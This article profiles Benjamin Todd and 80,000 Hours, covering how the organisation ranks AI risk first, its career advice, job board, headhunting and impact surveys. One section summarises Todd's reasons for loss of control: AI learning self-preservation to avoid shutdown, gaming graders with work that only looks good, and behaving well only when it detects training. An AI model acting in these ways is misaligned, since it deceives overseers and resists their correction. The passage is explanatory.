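# Benjamin Todd's influence on the flow of people into AI safety

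## Who Benjamin Todd is and why his advice puts AI first

Benjamin Todd is a British author and the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It is named after the length of a typical career, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. The organisation ranks risks from artificial intelligence (AI) as the most pressing problem to work on, and it steers people towards AI safety, the technical and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Todd ran the organisation for its first ten years and wrote much of its general advice. Colleagues wrote several of the texts that make the detailed case for prioritising AI risk, and one of his successors led the organisation when it turned almost wholly to AI.

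80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), Todd describes how it started. He was studying physics and philosophy at Oxford when the philosopher Toby Ord gave a talk at his college on how much more some charities achieve than others. About a week later, Todd signed a pledge to give away part of his income. He and William MacAskill then asked how much more good some jobs do than others, and in early 2011 they gave a talk on the question to just over 20 people. By Todd's count, about six of them later made big changes to their careers.

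Todd had an offer to work in investment at the time. He turned it down because he expected to move more than one person a year into a high-impact career, and he thought moving just one would do about as much good as his own career could. The founders called this reasoning the multiplier argument.

### Who decided what, and when

Todd and MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. The organisation added AI to its advice gradually. According to the notes to its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, it published its first blog post on the importance of AI in 2013 and its first list of pressing problems in 2014. Global catastrophic risks ranked third on that list, with AI as one example. In January 2016, 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?* called AI risk "an increasingly pressing cause" and invited readers who wanted to work on it to get in touch.

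That still did not put AI first. 80,000 Hours later wrote that it had ranked AI risks top "since 2016". If that is right, the change probably came in the months after the January article. Todd has said that he wrote a small call to arms in 2016, almost certainly this article, but he misdates one of its causes. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he lists the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol among the events behind it, but that match took place in March, after the article appeared. The article itself relied on the founding of OpenAI the month before it was published, and on a forecaster's 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years for human-level AI.

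The first edition of Todd's book, *80,000 Hours*, also came out in 2016. He stepped down as chief executive in May 2022. Todd (2022) wrote in *Leadership change at 80,000 Hours* that after ten years he had become less excited about overseeing parts of the operation. He became president, a role without set responsibilities, in which he hoped to write, advise on strategy and help with outreach.

Howie Lempel succeeded Todd as CEO and held the post for about six months. 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2021 and 2022 that after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Lempel went on leave to run the charity that 80,000 Hours was then a project of, and Brenton Mayer stood in for him. Wiblin (2024) named the permanent successor that January in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*. The selection committee asked Todd for his views, but he was not a member.

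In March 2025, under Bowerman, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its leaders now thought it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have guessed five years earlier. Laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so there was still time to influence them, and few people were trying. The organisation kept its older pages online but nearly stopped researching careers in other fields, a step some readers opposed. It made an exception for the new edition of Todd's book, which was almost ready and already had a publisher. Penguin published it in May 2026.

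Todd's authorship is clearest in the general advice. According to Wiblin and colleagues, he was the largest single contributor to the "key ideas" page, which ran to more than 20,000 words and was then the site's most-read page. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* also lists the current online career guide under his name. Authorship of the AI material is more mixed. EA Forum credits Robert Wiblin with the 2016 article that set out the ranking method. Hilton wrote the long 2022 profile of AI risk, which Arden Koehler edited and Lempel reviewed, and Qureshi (2026) makes the current general case in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Todd's own main texts on AI are the 2016 call to arms, a March 2025 article on when AGI might arrive, and the chapter of his book that ranks the world's problems.

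### How the ranking works

The ranking tries to estimate one quantity, the good that one more person does by joining the work on a problem. Nobody can observe that directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits it into three parts, in a scheme that the organisation took over from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that is also its largest funder:

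- **Scale:** how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- **Solvability:** what share of the problem would go away if the effort on it doubled.
- **Neglectedness:** how little effort the problem already gets, which fixes the percentage that one more person adds to the total.

Multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ increase in effort) × (increase in effort ÷ extra person)

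Because problems differ so widely, the organisation scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times more. Adding the scores is then the same as multiplying the factors. A field with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, one with 1,000 gets 6, and one with 10,000 gets 4. The organisation assumes diminishing returns here, because the first people to join a field take the best opportunities and later arrivals find less to do.

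AI safety is an example of this step. The 2022 profile estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the risk, so one more person added 1/300, or 0.33%, to the total effort. In a field of 3,000, the same person would add 0.03%. The field today is between those two sizes. 80,000 Hours cites a September 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese that found about 600 technical and 500 nontechnical researchers.

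The last column below shows the final result of the calculation, assuming that solving the problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points and that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem. Both figures are illustrative, though 1% matches an older solvability score that the organisation gave AI.

| People in the field | Effort added by one more | Neglectedness score | Cut in extinction risk per extra person |
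|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (2022) | 0.33% | 7.0 | 0.00033% |
| 1,100 (2025) | 0.09% | 5.9 | 0.00009% |
| 3,000 (hypothetical) | 0.03% | 5.0 | 0.00003% |

If nothing else had changed, a newcomer in 2025 would have done a little over a quarter as much good as a newcomer in 2022. In the book chapter, also published as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". That estimate is on the high side, since only about 600 of the people in McAleese's total do technical work.

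### Why AI still comes first

Part of Todd's answer is that a field of 1,000 people is still tiny. Millions of people work on climate change or global health, and he estimates that AI risks get less than 1% of the investment global health does. Only tens of people work directly on the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power, which is one of the AI risks he worries about most.

Todd puts AI first mainly because of the scale of the problem. He holds that future generations matter morally and could include vastly more people than are alive now, a view known as longtermism. On that view, the worst problems are existential risks, which could permanently destroy civilisation's future potential. He thinks AI could pose such a risk because of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, existing data centres could run millions of digital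 researchers, compared with fewer than 10,000 human researchers at the frontier today. He cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, that three years of progress would then most likely happen in one.

Todd gives four reasons why people might lose control of the resulting AI systems. Developers cannot write goals into a neural network; they can only reward behaviour they like and see what results. A system trained to pursue long-term goals is likely to learn self-preservation, since it achieves more if nobody switches it off. Training rewards work that looks good to the people or tests grading it, even if the work isn't good. And a system that can tell when it is being trained may behave well then and badly at other times. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at more than 5%, and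 Todd thinks 5% is too low.

He concludes from this that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times more valuable than work on the best global health programmes, which he already rates as 100 times more valuable than work on a typical American social cause. The second ratio makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it compares the best of one field with the average of another. In a note to the same chapter, 80,000 Hours says that comparing the best of both fields would give a ratio of more like 20.

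The current list no longer has a single entry for AI. In September 2026, *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* from 80,000 Hours listed "loss of control" first and "extreme power concentration" second, followed by engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Todd calls the top three nearly tied. A separate group of "emerging priorities" includes gradual disempowerment (the worry that people lose influence step by step even if AI systems do as they are told) and the moral status of digital minds. This group also follows from the neglectedness step. Todd expects that as more people enter AI safety, stranger problems with only a handful of people working on them may become the better choice.

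### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody can measure how large one would be or how much of it a doubling of effort would prevent. Rachel Sadoff, a student writing in 2020, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* that "hypothetical catastrophes can only be assigned hypothetical price tags". The same year Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued on 80,000 Hours' own podcast that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers they had influenced, though he still counted AI among the best things to work on. People who accept the framework can also rank problems differently. Anders Sandberg, in *Best problems to work on?*, weighed scale, neglect and solvability in much the same way and put AI third among existential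 risks, behind nuclear war and biotechnology.

80,000 Hours concedes much of this. It calls its exchange rates between kinds of benefit "our own considered judgement calls", says it does not fully explain the reasoning behind them, and says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to rank above a broad one, which now applies to its own list, where "loss of control" is ranked against the whole of global health.

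Todd replies that the ranking is a starting point. "Ultimately, however, what matters is not our list but your personal list," he writes, and he asks readers to use their own values and assumptions. He accepts that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on malaria, but says many concrete research projects now seem likely to help at least a bit. He also says his views have changed several times and could change again. His reasoning relies on the idea that problems differ by factors of 10 or 100, so rough inputs are enough.

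Rough estimates are good enough for scale if even a 1% chance of catastrophe makes AI an enormous problem. The reply is weakest on solvability. On the organisation's own scoring table, a problem scores four points lower, a factor of 100, if doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of it rather than 1%. That difference is as large as the whole advantage Todd claims for AI over global health, and a sceptic could not use any existing data to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

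### From a ranking to a career

Besides the ranking of problems, the choice of job depends on personal fit, or how well a given person would do the work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, enough to outweigh a difference in rank between two problems. So Todd advises people to choose an excellent opening on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on the top problem, and he tells great economists to look for ways to apply economics to AI risk before retraining in another field.

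Career capital comes next. It consists of the skills, contacts and credentials that help a person achieve more later, so its value depends on how much time is left to use it. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd gave the example of a year's training that makes someone 20% more productive, which makes up for the year spent training after four or five years. Such training is therefore worth considering even for someone who expects the decisive period to come within five years.

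Todd's advice depends directly on when he expects AGI. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, because the four drivers of progress at the time would probably all keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype.

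In October 2026, Todd reviewed his earlier forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and found that he had mostly underestimated progress. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and he now calls that estimate "woefully off". His forecasts for the length of software tasks that AI can complete were more accurate, and he may have been too optimistic about revenue. Todd was assessing his own forecasts, but he had made the main ones on a forecasting panel more than a year before. He blames the error on splitting the difference between an older, slower trend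 and a faster one that began in 2024 and has continued.

He plans around three scenarios, which he laid out in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on May 7, 2026:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks, above all in the supply of computing power, push automated research into the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

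Todd argues that a person's ability to help rises with time while the neglectedness of AI falls. The best year to aim for is where the two curves cross, usually a little later than the shortest forecast. Some people argue for acting as if the first scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person helping would make the most difference. Todd replies that a new graduate can do little by 2029, while someone with ten years in government might have 10 or 100 times more influence. Younger people should therefore lean towards the middle scenario, and people with established careers can concentrate on the first. He left listeners to assign their own probabilities to the three scenarios, and his October findings are a reason to give the first somewhat more weight.

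Todd told 80,000 Hours that people who want to move into AI safety now can do so in a matter of months. He recommends starting with a crash course, from a reading list or the training organisation BlueDot, and then choosing a broad direction: research, policy, communications, or the management and hiring that many groups say they lack most. Next, he suggests talking to as many people in the field as possible and asking them how to become the best possible candidate for a particular job in three months. He then advises applying widely, to fellowships as well as jobs, and using spare time to produce a piece of real work to show employers.

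Todd admits that many of these jobs attract many applicants for each place. He advises anyone who gets no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, in a start-up, in government or in another cause, and then try again. He did not move into AI himself when he first recommended it, and has said, "I almost wish I'd followed that advice more myself." In 2016 he judged that building up effective altruism suited his skills better, and he turned to AI only in the last few years.

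## How the advice reaches people and employers: the operating records

80,000 Hours runs free services for each step that Todd recommends, from reading up to applying for jobs, and publishes yearly figures on how many people use them. These figures are a good record of activity but give little evidence of the services' effect, and most of them do not separate AI from global health, climate change and the other areas the organisation covers.

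### From an article to a job

A software engineer who wants to do technical safety research and a law graduate who wants to work on AI policy might both start with a podcast episode or a video. The 80,000 Hours YouTube channel, AI in Context, opened in July 2025 with a film about AI 2027, a published scenario of AI overtaking human abilities within a few years. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours counted more than 10 million views. Its website has separate reviews of nine AI-focused career paths, so the engineer can read about technical research or AI security, and the graduate about governance or China-related work.

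Readers who sign up for the newsletter get a weekly email, and many get a free book. The newsletter mainly serves to bring readers back, and marketing staff saw reading jump on the pages it linked to. Bringing readers back matters because 80,000 Hours found that people who change careers do so, on average, about two years after first hearing of the organisation.

The next step is to apply for a call with an adviser. Abigail Hoskin and her colleagues took questions about the calls in *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* in September 2023. One of them estimated that each call takes an adviser about 2.25 hours, including preparation, introductions and follow-up emails.

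The advisers would have pointed the engineer towards a PhD or an ordinary machine learning job before a fellowship run by an effective altruism group, because technical research jobs had become very competitive and mentors were scarce. The skills gained that way would keep their value even if no safety job followed. For the reader interested in governance, which they thought was easier to enter, they recommended an introductory course and a guide to getting into the US government. They warned everyone not to conclude much from being rejected without an interview fewer than ten times.

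Advisers also introduce callers to people already in the field, including older people who could mentor them. The team has also made some small grants where a little money would make a career move possible.

The job board then lists vacancies the reader can apply for. Most of the AI roles it listed in 2023 and 2024 called for one to nine years' experience, and research was the skill employers wanted most. The engineer would have found more there than a new graduate. The graduate's better options are probably the early-career policy fellowships, which the board lists on a separate page; 26 were open in November 2026.

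Finally, employers may approach readers directly. 80,000 Hours used to survey people interested in reducing AI risk and share their answers with more than 100 potential employers and cofounders. It excluded roles that consisted of making AI more capable. It now collects the same information through a user portal on the job board, where a chatbot called AdvisorBot also helps people explore jobs and prepare for calls.

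Few people go through all this in order. In 2022, the job board was the second most common way into the website, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* notice for a head of job board. A reader who arrived there could apply for a job without having seen the argument for working on AI.

### Growth, and what advertising paid for

The table gives figures that 80,000 Hours published in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. It includes 2022, the year Todd left as chief executive.

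| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
| Advising applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
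| Vacancies listed | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

Applications for advising rose tenfold in four years, but the number of calls levelled off by 2022. There was about one call for every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024. The number of advisers limits the number of calls, so applications measure demand and are a poor guide to how many people got help. People who got a call in 2024 rated it 6.03 out of 7 on average.

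Clicks on vacancies more than doubled after 2022, so most of the growth came under Todd's successors. The organisation's total spending rose from about $15 for each hour people spent on its content in 2022 to about $18 in 2024. These figures are rough because the spending also covers advising and the job board, whose hours are not counted.

Part of the growth came from advertising. 80,000 Hours increased its marketing budget from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. It put $1.04 million of that into free books for new subscribers, $910,000 into sponsored spots with online creators and $338,000 into digital ads. New subscriptions rose from 30,000 to 167,000 a year. Staff could already see that people who came this way were less inclined to act on the advice than other readers, but thought the group included enough committed people to justify the cost.

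From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent a further $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships. On average, the results met or beat its expectations. But an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 found that the ads were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted, so 80,000 Hours cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It kept the book giveaway and moved effort into its own videos.

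Website visits fell afterwards, mainly because of the cut. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* notice for a web product lead put them at 3.5 million a year, about the same as in 2020. So the organisation had paid for much of the growth in visits between 2020 and 2024, and by its own analysis that traffic included fewer likely career changers than it had hoped.

### What the job board selects, and what it yields

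Staff check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts and users. They normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy when the employer and type of role are familiar. They spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes seek an outside opinion. A role qualifies if it could help directly with one of the priority problems, or if it builds career capital for doing so later. 80,000 Hours stresses that a listing endorses the role, not the organisation. It also tells readers to treat a role's absence from the board as neutral, because staff miss good openings, especially outside the US and UK.

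Users can sort the vacancies by date alone or by a score that combines date with a staff rating:

score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8

The exponent makes listings drop quickly in the ranking as they age. A role with a count of five working days ranks level with one at a count of one only if its rating plus one is about 18 times as high. A second version of the score uses an exponent of 1.1, which lowers the factor to about six and gives the staff's judgement more weight.

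80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through the board in 2024, or about one for every 6,800 clicks. These opportunities include fellowships, volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. The organisation thinks the true number could be up to three times higher, because placements take time to appear and many people never report them. At the top of that range, there would be one placement for about every 2,300 clicks. Neither ratio gives an applicant's odds, because one person can click on dozens of vacancies.

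80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that a survey of 91 organisations in late 2025 found about 181 placements that 80,000 Hours had not known about. This is consistent with a large undercount, though the placements may not all date from one year. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates. The median employer rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applications, the same as in 2024. Employers also reported more weak applicants than the year before, so a rise in clicks does not bring a matching rise in good candidates.

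A fifth of the top candidates is a lot for one source, but these numbers don't show how many of those candidates would have applied anyway. The board lists public vacancies, and a person already looking for AI safety work might well have found the same job on the employer's own page. Even if someone applied only because of the board, the employer would usually have hired somebody else otherwise, possibly somebody nearly as good. The employer's gain is then how much better the person hired was than the runner-up, which a count of placements doesn't measure.

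### How much of this concerns AI

80,000 Hours counted around 240,000 clicks to AI safety and policy roles in 2024, a quarter of all clicks on its job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board listed an average of 105 new AI-related roles a month in 2024, up from 63 in 2023. That is about 1,260 roles over the year, or 23% of all vacancies, compared with 15% in 2023. AI had been the organisation's top problem for eight years by then, but three-quarters of clicks still went to other roles. Some of those clicks would also have served AI careers indirectly, since the board lists general technical and government jobs as career capital.

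If clicks on AI roles led to placements at the same rate as other clicks, they would account for about 35 of the 142 known placements in 2024, or a little over 100 with the largest correction for undercounting. The real rate may well be lower because of the competition for technical safety jobs. Still, even 35 placements a year would be noticeable in a field of roughly 1,100 researchers if most went to newcomers rather than people changing jobs within the field. The published figures do not separate the two groups.

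80,000 Hours breaks down its placements from 2018 to 2024 by employer, not by problem. People have found work through its job board at AI employers including the research groups GovAI and Redwood Research, the model-testing organisation METR and the research centre Constellation. People have also found roles at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though critics dispute whether the board should list jobs at these three companies.

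After 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI in March 2025, the job board's staff began tagging the most important AI roles, rebuilt the page of recommended organisations around AI, and spent less time searching for jobs in other fields. In November 2026, 47 of the 54 entries on that page were labelled "AI safety & policy". The page lists only employers that 80,000 Hours chooses to highlight, so this proportion is not comparable with the 23% of vacancies in 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 95 open roles between them, all in safety, policy or security.

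The board nevertheless remained broader than the organisation's other services until July 2026, when it stopped carrying mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced the change. Its writer, a staff member, had seen AI improve faster that year than expected and concluded that work on AI was now worth far more relative to work in the other three fields. Because "we could be wrong", 80,000 Hours slightly widened its criteria for early-career roles in those fields and added more prominent links to other job boards.

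Advising changed earlier. In 2023 the advisers said they did not count how many callers they thought should go into AI safety, so the AI share of the 1,300 to 1,500 calls a year in that period cannot be calculated. After March 2025 the team became more selective about applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to people who seemed able to contribute to AI safety soon. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* notice for an adviser described the problems its callers wanted to work on as "largely AI safety", with a smaller share for biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas. The advertised job also included designing analyses of whether advising works.

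80,000 Hours' media work has also shifted toward AI. In the strategy it published in May (80,000 Hours, 2026), the goals for the podcast and the video team mention only AI, while those for the website and Todd's book still cover high-impact careers in general.

### Lists of candidates for employers

Sourcing is the service most directly linked to hiring, and since 2023 it has worked mostly for AI safety organisations. An earlier version ran from 2018 to January 2021, while Todd was in charge. The organisation paused it because early data suggested it achieved less per dollar than advising. It restarted the service in 2023, under later leaders, when there were more AI safety jobs to fill and less time to fill them.

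A search used to take a member of staff two to five hours. In April 2025 the team launched an automated version. The hiring manager fills in a form, a language model draws up a list from the database, and a person checks the list before sending it, which takes as little as five minutes. The team delivered 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, compared with its previous quarterly record of 47.

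By mid-2025, 491 searches since the restart had led to 24 known placements in which the search made some difference, or about 5%. This probably understates the success rate, because more than half of the searches dated from 2025 and many of those employers would still have been hiring. For 2024 alone, 80,000 Hours reports 165 searches and 14 placements, about 8%, although its own review gives 129 searches for that year.

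These 14 cases come with a better test of impact than the job board has. In each, the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route, so that person probably would not have got the job without the list. This doesn't show who would have got the job instead, or whether the person hired was already working on AI safety elsewhere.

In late 2025 the team moved its development effort from automation back towards searches that a person runs with AI's help, because it judged that a few excellent candidate lists for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist* job notice from August 2026, a headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, uses Anthropic's Claude to write criteria for the role, reviews the 100 to 300 people who score highest and picks the ones worth sending.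 In the previous quarter, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted its candidates more than 2,000 times, or about 11 times per search.

Lucia De Santis wrote in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. "Helped to place" may be a looser standard than the one behind the 14 cases, so the two numbers do not show that the success rate has risen. The main constraint she named was that about half of the people employers eventually hired for the roles in question had never been in the database, which holds more than 16,000 people, so no improvement in the search would have found them.

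## What surveys and case studies say about career changes

80,000 Hours asks people what they would have done without its advice. It looks for "plan changes", cases in which someone reports shifting their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expects to do more good as a result. Staff find these cases through reader surveys and by following up with people they have advised. Two other organisations have surveyed people in effective altruism about what influenced them.

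### Scoring a career change

By 2018, 80,000 Hours staff sorted plan changes into four classes worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The score depended on how likely the change was to happen anyway and how much it raised the good the person would do. For the highest scores, staff spoke to the person, wrote up the case and usually asked people in the field to estimate the change's value. If someone did not follow through, staff lowered the score. The table shows what typically earned each score, according to the notes 80,000 Hours (2019) published with its review of 2018.

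| Points | Typical case | Recorded, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new pledge to give away income, or a move to build career capital with an uncertain result | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with AI safety in mind, an entry-level policy job, or about a 10% chance of a 100-point change | 133 |
| 100 | A promising post in a priority career, such as AI strategy researcher at OpenAI | 20 |
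| 1,000 | A similar move with about ten times the impact | 1 |

Some people appear in more than one row, because staff counted a change again when they raised its score.

Staff originally intended a 100-point change to be worth very roughly $1 million to $10 million in donations. They later decided that the gaps between the classes should be wider. Under their revised weights, the 21 recorded changes scored at 100 or more made up about 70% of the organisation's estimate of its own impact.

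The count of small changes depended heavily on how hard staff looked for them. One-point changes fell from 632 in 2017 to 487 in 2018. Staff attributed the drop mainly to their removal of several prominent survey requests from the website. The number of people who filled in the impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909.

80,000 Hours (2017) reported 50 new career changes that year in its larger, 10-point category. It listed technical AI safety first among the destinations, followed by other AI roles. Fewer people moved into technical AI research in 2018, after the organisation raised its bar for recommending that career.

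### Three people who moved into AI

In 2016 Zac Kenton was a doctoral student in theoretical physics in London and planned to stay in academia. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide, got involved in the community and decided to move towards AI safety. After his PhD he worked as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues shared that interest. In an advising session, 80,000 Hours put him in touch with AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. He then became a machine learning postdoc at Oxford. According to OATML's *Zac Kenton*, a profile by his Oxford research group, he later joined DeepMind's AGI safety team. In *About me*, Kenton gives his current job as research scientist in AI safety at DeepMind and lists earlier research posts under Owain Evans in Oxford and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, so several other people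 also helped him into the field.

Carina Prunkl has a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. Reading 80,000 Hours made her aware of AI governance, and she applied for advising, which led her to a research scholars programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She was accepted and began working on the ethics and governance of AI. The International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists her as one of two lead writers and gives her affiliation as Inria, a French computer science institute. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel, so her role is prominent in the field.

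The third case is about timing. Michael Page was a lawyer who was "earning to give", or working in a well-paid job in order to donate. An 80,000 Hours article on shortages of skilled people persuaded him to leave. He became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), then an adviser on AI policy at OpenAI, and later a research fellow at CSET, an AI policy think tank. In its main review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) cited his case as an example of a 100-point change. Page estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work about two years earlier than he would have started otherwise. By that estimate, the change added about two years of work to the field, much less than a whole career.

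80,000 Hours picked these cases as good examples of its work. They are fair evidence that a physicist or philosopher can go from reading a general career guide or an article to a serious job in AI safety, with an adviser's help, but they don't show how often this happens. Of the 267 people the organisation advised from 2014 to 2016, four had made a 100-point change by the end of 2018.

### An outside check halved the estimate

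Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people who made the top career changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said the organisation had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

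80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls this the most important mistake the organisation found in 2019. Staff concluded that they had been too quick to believe they had changed someone's long-term career direction, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism and might have made the move anyway with the community's help. Five changes that had scored 100 or more failed the new standard. If all five were among the 21 recorded by the end of 2018, they made up nearly a quarter of the cases that accounted for most of the total. Staff also found that when they had only sped up a move, they had not properly allowed for the career capital the person would have gained in the meantime.

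The organisation dropped the points and built two new measures. "Top plan changes" are the few cases that account for most of the value, and staff investigate each one in depth. "Criteria-based plan changes" cover a wider group, and staff can rate them more quickly because they use fixed rules. In the *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Todd reported 11 net new top plan changes for 2020 (12 added and one removed on re-evaluation) and 188 criteria-based ones.

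Todd also reported that 80,000 Hours had probably caused more plan changes in 2017 than in 2018 or 2019, even though its budget had grown. Staff had recorded ten 100-point changes in 2018 and only two in 2017, but they counted each change in the year they learned of it. On average, it took about a year from joining the newsletter to reporting a plan change, and two more years before staff scored it at 100, so many of the 2018 cases began well before 2018. The organisation's leading guess about 2017 was that rapid audience growth from 2015 had brought in a group of people who were ready to change careers, which could only happen once. If so, reaching more people later would not have produced career changes at the same rate.

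### Asking the readers

In the 2022 user survey, which gives the broadest count, 1,021 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Of these, 266 said that they had taken a different job or graduate course and that there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Staff rated 19 of the 266 cases as most impressive and another 69 as moderately impressive.

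Because of the 30% threshold, 266 is the most changes the organisation could have caused. If every one of those respondents had been exactly at the threshold, it would have caused about 80. The true figure would be somewhere between 80 and 266 if all the respondents judged their own chances correctly, which is a strong assumption. The total also covers every problem area. Among all respondents to the survey, 59% counted AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, but this opinion about priorities doesn't show how many of the 266 went into AI.

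Nobody can calculate a success rate from these numbers either, because the survey mostly reached people who liked 80,000 Hours enough to stay in contact. 80,000 Hours advertised it three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast, emailed everyone it had advised, and had team leaders write personally to people their programmes had helped. It also wrote to some applicants it had turned down, which will have brought in a few less satisfied people. It is unsurprising, then, that 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers. The same proportion had already heard of effective altruism when they found 80,000 Hours.

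### Surveys of the wider movement

The EA Survey covers people involved in effective altruism, whether or not they use 80,000 Hours. Among respondents who joined the movement in 2018, 25% had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% of those who joined in 2016. In the 2024 survey, 59% of respondents mentioned 80,000 Hours as "important for getting involved in EA", more than mentioned any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned 80,000 Hours, and only personal connections were mentioned more often.

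The second question is more closely related to careers, but neither is about changing jobs. Someone can get involved in effective altruism by donating to malaria charities and never think about AI. The 59% is good evidence that 80,000 Hours brings people into a movement from which AI safety organisations recruit, but weak evidence about how many go on to work for them.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* has the most detail on both benefit and harm. Asked to choose up to three factors that had most influenced their "personal ability to have a positive impact", 37.1% of respondents chose the 80,000 Hours website and 20.6% chose its podcast. 80,000 Hours was also by far the most common answer to a question about what, in the past year, had changed respondents' minds or taught them something important about their path to impact. When asked what had had "a negative impact" on their involvement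 in effective altruism, 57.5% chose none of the factors listed. The most common factor chosen was personal contacts, at 13.2%, followed by 80,000 Hours, at 9.6%.

Rethink Priorities thinks the negative figure is high partly because more people have dealt with 80,000 Hours than with most of the other items. That can't be the whole explanation, because respondents seldom chose the EA Newsletter, which is also widely read. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not give a net effect, because one question was about doing good, the other was about involvement in a movement, and neither measured how large the influence was. People whom 80,000 Hours had put off altogether probably did not take the survey.

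### The funder's survey

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed a more select group between September and November 2020. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes about 200 people whom the foundation or its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers. Most were involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. Of the group, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Most of the influences they reported probably dated from 2015 to 2018, when Todd was running 80,000 Hours.

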